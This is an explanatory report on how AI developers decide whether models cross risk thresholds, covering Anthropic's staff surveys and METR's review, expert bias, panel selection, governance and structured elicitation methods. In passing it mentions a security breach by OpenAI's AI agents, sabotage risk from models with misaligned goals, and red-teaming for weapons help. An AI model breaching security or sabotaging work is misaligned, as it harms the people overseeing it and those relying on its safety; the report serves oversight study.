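METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of evidence outside Anthropic's risk report. METR's own tests of the model supported this conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which METR found useful but not sufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence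 in the report.

Some of that evidence didn't exist in February. Anthropic had to rate the model around the time of its release, before the public had used it, so a good outcome doesn't show that the survey was good enough for the decision.

METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it contacted. It also expected Anthropic to correct the missing answer and restore the word "modest". It therefore wrote an updated review without those two issues. When METR published both versions in May, it recommended that readers use the original.

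Anthropic acknowledged in its system card that its argument was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that the company was in a "gray zone". It also reported that the model had failed at a significant number of real tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward, which is better evidence than an opinion about what the model might do in three months.

The survey also had less practical effect than its prominence suggests, because Anthropic's obligations would have been much the same if all 16 people had said yes. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Opus 4.6 already had the security, and Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk as a precaution.

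### Later surveys

Anthropic repeated the survey in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. According to the model's system card, one of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the participants, but it didn't discuss them this time.

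The number of worried people rose from zero in the published result for Opus 4.6 to five. But the share fell slightly, from 31% to 28%, when compared with the first answers for Opus 4.6. The second comparison is fairer because neither figure includes follow-ups, but it suggests that the survey measures progress poorly. Either the samples were too small to show the difference between the models, or people expected more of a junior researcher once AI could do more of the job.

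By then, Anthropic had also changed the threshold, so that a model would cross it only if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Five people's opinion that a model might replace a junior colleague was weak evidence that it could do either.

Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and 40-fold productivity is what doubles it, the power is about 0.19. Fourfold productivity then speeds progress up by

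4^0.19 ≈ 1.3.

The low result depends mostly on the power, which is another estimate, and it would be reassuring even if staff had overstated their productivity.

Anthropic also tracked a combined score from many benchmarks. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, that score rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the data. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the main advances to find out whether AI had caused the acceleration, and they credited human research. Researchers may give themselves too much credit, so this measurement also depended on staff opinion. Anthropic also checked early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found each contribution smaller or different than people had first thought. It acknowledges that checking only the positive claims introduces some selection bias, a weakness shared by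 the February follow-ups.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its framework, judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, and Anthropic ultimately relied mainly on that judgment. The officer could draw on what many colleagues had seen, and the system card includes several examples of the model's failures. But Anthropic concedes that the basis for this judgment is hard to show to outsiders, whereas a survey at least leaves a record that outsiders such as METR can criticize.

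By August, Anthropic had a new test called CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his commentary on the company's second report. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, leaving out tasks that Mythos Preview does reliably. An internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench is more objective than a survey, but the 85% line is a judgment, like the 0.6 line before it. Mowshowitz also notes that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say that AI could fully replace junior employees within several months.

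The August report also looked at other fields, as METR had wanted. In biotechnology, physical bottlenecks had so far kept AI from shortening development much. For robotics, the estimate of a 10% speedup came from one interviewee. These answers support the idea that AI research is an early warning for other fields, but they are even weaker evidence than a survey of 16 people.

Axios reports that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in automated research. Anthropic rated the risk "low", which the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes as staying at "low" with less conviction. But the February report had used both "very low" and "low", so we can't tell from the labels whether Anthropic thought the risk had risen. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model remained well below its human researchers and was speeding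 up research in line with current trends. It added that METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

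## Do incentives and the choice of experts tilt the judgment?

Anthropic's survey asked employees a question whose answer affected their employer's plans. Even experts who reason well may lean toward the answer that suits whoever pays them. Incentives can affect a threshold decision when a company chooses its experts, when those experts form their opinions, and when executives decide what to do with the advice. The best experimental evidence on how an employer affects experts' opinions comes from the courts.

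### Experts who knew which side had hired them

In some US cases, the prosecution and the defense each hire a psychologist to assess how likely a sex offender is to reoffend. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether such experts favor the side that hires them. The researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop in exchange for paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of case files.

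The agency's review was a cover story. Weeks later, 108 experts came back and met a real lawyer, who told a randomly chosen group that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defense. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the lawyer talked for 15 minutes and the job paid $400. Both groups then scored the same files.

On the three main cases, experts on the prosecution side gave scores averaging about three points higher than those on the defense side on the PCL-R, a 40-point checklist for psychopathy. The study's largest effect size (*d*), the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, was 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average expert on the prosecution side gives a higher score than 80% of the experts on the defense side.

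Murrie and Boccaccini also paired each expert on one side with experts on the other. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them*, a 2013 blog post, reports that in more than a quarter of the pairs, the scores differed by over six points in the direction that favored each expert's side. Chance alone should produce such a gap about 2% of the time. But not every expert was biased, and Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most people in the field try to be objective.

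The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side was closer to the truth. Suppose the truth lay halfway between them, with each side off by 1.5 points, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 3.5. Bias would then account for about 15% of one expert's expected squared error, but about 65% of the error in the average of ten experts from the same side. An employer's influence would therefore be hard to notice in any one expert, even if it caused most of the panel's error.

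The effect was smaller on a second instrument, the Static-99R, which is more structured and leaves less to personal judgment, according to a Palo Alto University article for forensic psychologists. The effect may also be more likely when the evidence is flawed, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, which summarizes a 2016 study in which 100 specialists reviewed a police interview with a child. Both findings are a concern for AI thresholds, because the evidence is often ambiguous and phrases such as "significantly help" leave a lot to judgment.

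People also seem to get better results from tools they designed. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compares studies of three tools for predicting reoffending. The correlation between predicted and actual reoffending was 0.37 in studies by the tools' designers and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The difference may not be due to bias, because designers may use their own tools more carefully. Still, an AI company that designs, runs and grades its own tests is in a similar position.

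Fifteen minutes with a lawyer is a weaker influence than years at an AI company, whose staff often own its stock. But many safety staff took their jobs because they worry about the technology, and they may feel more loyal to safety than to the company.

### Who gets onto the panel

A company can tilt the judgment without influencing anyone's opinion, by choosing experts who already agree with it. Experts also select themselves by deciding which work to accept. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would work on death penalty cases for the prosecution, the defense or the court. Eighteen would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. Another 140 would work for anyone, 42 would refuse all such cases, and six would work only for the court.

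On a scale from 1 to 9, with higher numbers meaning more support for the death penalty, the 18 averaged 2.0 and the 140 averaged 3.3. A prosecutor could therefore hire from a pool that averaged 3.3, and a defense lawyer from one that averaged 3.2. Self-selection barely separated the two pools. Lawyers could create a much larger gap by choosing carefully within each pool, but the survey didn't measure that effect.

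Self-selection could tilt a panel on AI risk in either direction. Specialists who think companies shouldn't build these models may refuse to advise them, while those who think the danger is far-fetched may not want to spend days studying it. Suppose half of qualified specialists put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 20%, and the other half put it at 2%. A panel of ten would average 16.4% with eight members from the worried half, and 5.6% with two. If the company adds safeguards at 10%, its choice of panel determines whether it adds them, even if every member is honest.

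Anthropic used a small group of experts to assess whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons, and concluded that it had not. Anthropic based this conclusion mostly on red-teaming, in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model and found its strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance inadequate.

Independent reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. But they noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If three specialists picked at random all think that a model falls short, up to 63% of all such specialists could still disagree, at 95% confidence. With nine specialists, the limit is 28%. A larger panel would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not correct a biased choice of members.

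The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, had understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the resources. A million tokens cost about $50 at a related model's price, while a specialist's time on the task costs roughly $300 to $750. Equal spending isn't necessarily a fair test either, but Anthropic could have shown how the score changed with a larger budget.

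### Who makes the final decision

At Anthropic, staff specialists write the risk report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The company's leaders appoint the group's members to renewable one-year terms. The leaders can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision.

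There are good reasons to give executives the final say, since someone has to be accountable and urgent decisions can't wait for a committee to agree. But they are also responsible for revenue and keeping up with competitors. Advisers who want another term also have a reason not to recommend too many expensive delays.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that different senior staff now handle different dangers, and Constantin worries that no single team has a full view of the risks.

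The executives who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold can also propose changing the threshold. By April 2026, Anthropic had raised its threshold for automated AI research well above the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. In July, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace steady. Both changes made the threshold harder to reach, and the first came soon after some Anthropic staff had said that a model could meet the old one.

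Anthropic says it made the July change because the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate. That reason is sensible, but a company that wanted to avoid crossing its own threshold would make the same change, so outsiders can't judge the motive from the text. OpenAI could face the same suspicion because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it is rewriting its framework just as its models reach the highest thresholds.

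### When competitors are less careful

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In the current policy, some of its promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic builds a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match their protections, delaying as needed.

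Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. Its duty to delay therefore depends on its own judgment of other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards, which gives it an incentive to conclude that a careless competitor is close.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other developer. If the other developer blocked 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocked 95%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective, so the main protection is OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk.

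Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the world could end up less safe. This may be true, but measuring each company's risk against everyone else's can make every company look harmless. Suppose one unprotected model raises the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and a second raises it only to 1.6%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds 0.1 percentage points given the other's, even though the two models together add 1.3. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the Trust when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision.

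### What outside reviewers can do

Anthropic requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The finding on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons didn't require one, no matter how few experts it relied on. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review of any risk report.

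Even a required review may come too late to affect the initial decision. Reviewers receive the report after the executives have approved it, within a week of the board receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to work toward completing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the Trust's approval. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and they shouldn't depend entirely on work from AI companies. These rules are good protection against reviewers who are too friendly to Anthropic, but they do much less about reviewers who benefit from finding danger.

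METR worked under tighter restrictions when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication. It did neither, and METR published serious criticisms. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. Still, even an unused veto could affect what reviewers write, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

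Anthropic gave outside groups a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess dangers such as autonomous behavior, but it has disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. The independent reviewers suggested an approach that SecureBio had described in a report on a recent Anthropic risk report. Under this approach, an assessor would see all the private evidence behind a decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. This would be a substantial improvement for a judgment that relies on a few experts' impressions, because the assessor could check what those experts said.

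### Disagreeing with an employer

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, includes accounts from both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

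The researchers believe OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security breach by its AI agents. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

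Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to protect secrets, and safety staff can mishandle them like anyone else. But the dismissals could discourage dissent even if they were justified, because colleagues may not know what they are allowed to say. The three researchers said they feared this had already happened. If worried staff say less, executives will hear risk estimates that are too low.

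OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies to protect dissent. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework and request a summary of test results. Anthropic accepts anonymous complaints, promises to protect people who make them, and bans non-disparagement terms that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. In July, however, it narrowed its promise of fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic made the change to protect very sensitive information as it grew, but fewer people can now spot a mistake.

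### Reasons to overstate the danger

People who study a danger usually chose it because they thought it was serious, and their funding may depend on others agreeing. A biosecurity group that concluded AI adds little risk would have a harder time raising money for work on AI. Alarming findings also attract more attention than reassuring ones.

Specialists sometimes give higher estimates than generalists, as biological risk experts did in the 2022 tournament and virologists did before the laboratory trial. But AI specialists also expected faster progress on AI tests than superforecasters did, and the specialists were more accurate. A high estimate from a specialist may reflect self-interest, self-selection or better knowledge, and these comparisons can't separate them.

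Blame may be a stronger incentive than money. An expert who misses a dangerous model could be blamed for a catastrophe, while few people remember a false alarm. An expert might warn that a model has crossed a threshold even when the probability is only 10%, which is reasonable if everyone understands the warning that way. But if executives think the warning means the threshold has probably been crossed, and add their own margin of caution, they count the same caution twice. Asking experts only for a probability, and letting the decision-maker weigh the consequences of each kind of error, would avoid this.

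Companies can benefit from warnings too, because calling a model dangerous also advertises how capable it is. OpenAI's announcement that Astra might have reached the Critical level could have served that purpose, but publicity doesn't explain the whole episode well. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused some work on Astra and also its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error. The security breach contributed to the second pause, so the pauses aren't purely a measure of how seriously OpenAI took the threshold.

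### Bias, or only the opportunity for it?

Much of the AI record shows that companies could tilt a judgment, not that they have done so.

| Part of the record | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Anthropic followed up only with the five staff whose answers implied more risk | A one-sided step in a real threshold decision, but not a motive |
| Anthropic made its automated research threshold harder to reach as models improved | A change that favored the company, with a plausible technical reason |
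| OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and Anthropic added ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that it needed them | Willingness to make some decisions that cost money |
| Executives have the final say, and Anthropic could veto METR's review | Opportunity |
| A few experts assessed Mythos 5.1 for novel weapons | Opportunity, and a lot of room for chance error |
| OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers | A possible threat to dissent, with the reasons in dispute |
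| Specialists often give higher estimates than generalists | A possible bias toward overstatement, or better knowledge |

The follow-ups to Anthropic's survey are the clearest case because they changed the published result, although METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure. The costly decisions show that companies sometimes act against their commercial interests, but they don't show how companies would judge a less obvious case.

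An experiment like Murrie's could measure the effect directly. Researchers would give biosecurity specialists the same file of test results and tell half of them that an AI company had hired them, and the other half that a safety regulator had. They would need about 60 specialists for a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the biggest one in Murrie's study, and about 170 for an effect of *d* = 0.5.

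## Which structured methods reduce bias, and how well do they work?

Honest experts with no stake in the answer can still be overconfident or defer to a famous colleague. Structured expert judgment is meant to limit such errors. The organizers decide in advance how to choose experts, question them and combine their answers. The four best-known protocols are Delphi, the Sheffield framework (SHELF), IDEA and Cooke's classical model. In all four, experts first answer in private, so nobody can copy a senior colleague. The protocols differ mainly in whether experts then talk to each other and whether anyone tests how good their answers are.

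### Delphi

In the classic Delphi method, experts fill in a questionnaire anonymously, without ever meeting. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts fill it in again. After two or more rounds, the facilitator combines the final answers, often with a simple average. Saeri and colleagues used this method in their study of AI experts.

Anonymity protects against deference, because experts can't tell which answers came from the panel's most eminent members, but it doesn't protect against errors that everyone shares. Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that answers can converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate. They think accuracy is more likely to improve if the summary includes the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

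Delphi also makes misunderstandings hard to notice. The European Food Safety Authority once tried a version in which experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, and it emailed them detailed instructions. According to O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the experts' answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the instructions.

### SHELF

O'Hagan helped to develop SHELF, in which four to eight experts meet with a trained facilitator, often for a whole day.

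1. Before the meeting, the organizers collect the evidence in a dossier, and the experts add anything that is missing. This reduces availability bias, because everyone has the dull evidence in front of them as well as the memorable cases.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside that range. Anyone who might believe the report should widen the range.
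3. Each expert writes down a median and then two quartiles, which together divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts.
4. The facilitator reveals all the answers, and the experts discuss why they differ.
5. The group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to the group's answers and describes what it implies, and the experts correct it if necessary.

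In the private stage, the facilitator never suggests a number, because even a number in a question can act as an anchor. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on his training courses for the probability that a census figure was above 2 million and the probability that it was above 8 million. On average, those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both.

SHELF uses quartiles because people are bad at judging extremes. In another of O'Hagan's exercises, people imagined driving a customer to an airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% sure of not exceeding, and others gave one they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was a single small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% limit give whatever feels safe.

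Reaching a final agreement exposes experts to the group pressure that the private stage avoids. In 2014, O'Hagan ran a workshop for the UK Department of Health on long-term illness among people aged 85 and over. The five experts agreed on a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4% by 2035, although four of them had privately given at least 25%. O'Hagan recalls that they had reasons for the lower figure, but the written record omits them. He also reports that his experts have never failed to agree on what the impartial observer would believe. Imagining this observer might help people compromise, or they might feel obliged to agree after spending a day together.

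### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people, who can take part from home. Participants first research the questions and answer privately. They then see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them, while a facilitator asks questions such as what could make the true value unusually high. Finally, they answer again in private, and an analyst averages the second answers. Because participants don't have to agree, IDEA keeps most of the benefit of discussion with less pressure to conform.

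In one of their examples, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, only three people changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. Using the median would also have limited the outlier's effect, but it would not have revealed whether that expert had a good reason for the estimate.

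When estimating a quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value (*L*), the highest plausible value (*U*), a best guess (*B*), and their confidence that the truth lies between *L* and *U* (*C*). The analyst then stretches or shrinks each range to the same level of confidence *S*, usually 80% or 90%. The new lower limit is

*B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*,

and the upper limit follows the same rule. An expert who expects 40% of novices to complete a task, and is 50% sure that the share lies between 30% and 60%, would end up with an 80% range of 24% to 72%.

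This rule works badly for the small, lopsided quantities in risk estimates. Suppose an expert's best guess is that ten groups will attempt an attack in a decade, their lowest plausible value is two, and they are 50% confident that their range contains the true number. The rule then gives a lower limit of −2.8 groups. Hemming and colleagues cut off impossible limits, which would raise this one to zero. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale would give about 0.8 groups, which makes more sense.

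A more serious problem is that analysts usually average the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. If one expert's range is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100, the averaged range is 45 to 55, which both experts consider almost impossible. Averaging the two probability distributions instead would put half the probability near each expert's answer.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report results for both kinds of average in 33 professional studies. Averaging limits produced ranges that failed a standard calibration test in 18 studies, while averaging distributions failed in one. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge this evidence but still prefer averaging limits for now, because it is simpler and participants understand it. That seems like the wrong choice for a safety threshold, because averaging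 limits makes the panel look more certain than it is. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA in a pilot study of AI-assisted cyberattacks but asked for single probabilities, so this problem did not arise.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi, SHELF and IDEA don't require anyone to check whether the experts are good at estimating, and credentials can't replace that check. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) cites research that found no correlation between experts' credentials, or their colleagues' recommendations, and the quality of their judgments about uncertain facts.

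In risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. TU Delft's *Questions of interest and calibration questions* explains that the correct answers usually come from official data or reports that are not public. Experts answer alone, without seeing each other's estimates. The organizers then give more weight to the experts who did well on the seed questions.

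For each question, an expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true value should fall in them with probabilities

*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Let *s* be the shares of *N* true values that actually fell in the four intervals. The test statistic is

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ),

where an empty interval contributes zero. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds *T*. Roughly, it is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

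The table shows scores for ten seed questions. The first column gives the number of true values in each interval, from lowest to highest.

| True values | What happened | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | Two true values fell outside the expert's 90% ranges | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | None fell outside | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | Four fell outside | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 2, 7, 1, 0 | The expert's median was too high nine times out of ten | 8.7 | 0.03 |
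| 4, 1, 1, 4 | Eight fell outside | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

For the first row, the sum is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.044, and multiplying by 2*N* = 20 gives 0.89. The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half of a true value to fall in an interval. Analysts usually treat a score below 0.05 as a fail.

An expert could avoid surprises by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of that range covered by the expert's interval *k*, the information score for the question is

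Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ),

and the expert's overall score *I* is the average over all the seed questions. On a range from 0 to 100, percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, while 10, 50 and 90 score only 0.04.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, *C* × *I*. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined panel the highest score on the seed questions. A TU Delft course includes a worked example with three fictional experts.

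| | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.000036 | 1.418 | 0.007% |
| Expert B | 0.608 | 0.558 | 43.4% |
| Expert C | 0.327 | 1.354 | 56.6% |

Expert A gives the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because calibration scores vary by factors of thousands and information scores vary much less. Expert C gets more weight than Expert B, who is better calibrated, because C gives narrower ranges.

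Weights like these could easily change a safety decision. If A put the chance that a model had crossed a threshold at 90%, B at 10% and C at 20%, the plain average would be 40%, but the weighted average would be 16%.

Cooke's method mainly targets overconfidence, but it also detects a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. It gives more weight to experts who showed less bias on the seed questions but doesn't reduce any expert's own bias, so it can't help if every expert is wrong in the same way about the question of interest. Experts also lose the chance to correct each other's mistakes.

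### Do performance weights work?

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation Using the Classical Model to Validate Experts* that fewer than a third of the experts tested in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score was on average 890,000 times the worst expert's. In seven studies, even the best expert was not statistically accurate.

Most of the individual experts failed, but the equally weighted average of their distributions passed in 32 of the 33 studies. When overconfident people disagree, averaging their distributions produces a wider one, which corrects much of the overconfidence. An AI company could get this benefit without writing seed questions.

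Performance weights therefore have to beat a strong alternative that takes very little effort. In Colson and Cooke's comparison, performance weights got a higher combined score (calibration times information) in 32 of the 33 studies. But this comparison favors performance weights, because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them.

A fairer test is to set the weights on some of the questions and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for every possible choice of 80% of the questions. With ten questions, for example, they set weights on eight and tested them on the other two, in all 45 combinations. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand, but their typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

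That advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted panels, but their calibration scores were about a quarter lower. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands within a panel. The loss matters more for safety thresholds than for most uses, since a company that wants to rule out having crossed one needs wide enough ranges. Equal weights may be safer for that decision, even though performance weights have the higher combined score.

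Performance weights also help more when the panel's best expert passes the calibration test. The typical advantage was 1.54 in studies where this happened and 1.14 in the others. A panel on biological agents was one of the clearest successes, with performance weights roughly doubling the combined score. But in a study labeled San Diego, they cut the score by more than half.

Later evidence also mildly favors performance weights. Hanea, McBride and colleagues found that they did slightly better than equal weights on forecasts of world events, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hanea, Hemming and Nane cite an analysis of 322 experts in 63 studies in which performance weights usually did better.

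### Clemen's objections and Cooke's replies

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method rewards experts for reporting their honest beliefs about each quantity and whether it works beyond the questions used to set the weights.

One real weakness is that experts can game the calibration score, because it depends only on how many true values fall in each interval. With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert could get these counts by giving one absurdly high range, one absurdly low range, and 18 enormous ranges, nine with medians that are obviously too low and nine with medians that are obviously too high. The calibration score would be a perfect 1, although none of the answers would be honest.

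The information score reduces the gain from this trick, and experts who care about their reputations are unlikely to try it. Cooke defends the scoring by arguing that honest reporting is the best strategy over a large set of questions. He also argues that scoring each question separately can hide bad calibration. For example, under the usual scoring rules, someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss gets the same total score whether 50 or all 100 of 100 tosses land heads.

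Cooke (2008) agreed that Clemen's second question was the most important. Clemen had removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the remaining questions, and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce at least nine wins about 21% of the time. When other researchers extended this test to 40 studies, they found no significant difference between the two weightings.

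Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favor the first expert by 4 to 1. The weighted average then gives tails a probability of only 32%, and the analyst tests it on the removed tail. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse. Over ten tosses, this makes the weighted forecast look about 100 times worse than it should.

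Using 80% of the questions to set the weights probably has a milder form of the same problem, so 26 wins out of 33 may understate the benefit.

However, other features of the tests favor Cooke's method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the early tests judged the method by the same combined score that it uses to set weights. Colson and Cooke tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them, but they kept the combined score. They also cite an analysis by other researchers that used a simpler measure. In 74% of its 75 million test predictions, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one. These predictions reuse the same few hundred questions in different combinations, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. Still, they make it unlikely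 that the choice of score explains the whole advantage.

### How many seed questions are enough?

Bolger and Rowe, two other critics, argue that ten seed questions are too few to measure calibration. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. As the table of scores shows, an expert whose 90% ranges miss the true answer on four of ten questions can still pass. But ten questions are enough to identify someone who misses eight. Cooke's method is therefore better at excluding very poor estimators than at ranking decent ones, and small differences in weight between experts who pass mean very little.

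Related seed questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that well-calibrated experts can fail the calibration test because one unexpected event affects many of the answers. For example, if all the questions concern food prices in different countries, a drought nobody expected could push most of the true values above every expert's range. In Calleo's simulations, the usual test failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%.

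Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A simple correction is to multiply *T* by the ratio of the effective number of questions to the actual number. If an expert has *T* = 10 on 20 questions that are equivalent to 12 independent ones, the corrected value is 6. This raises the expert's calibration score from 0.02 to 0.11, which is enough to pass.

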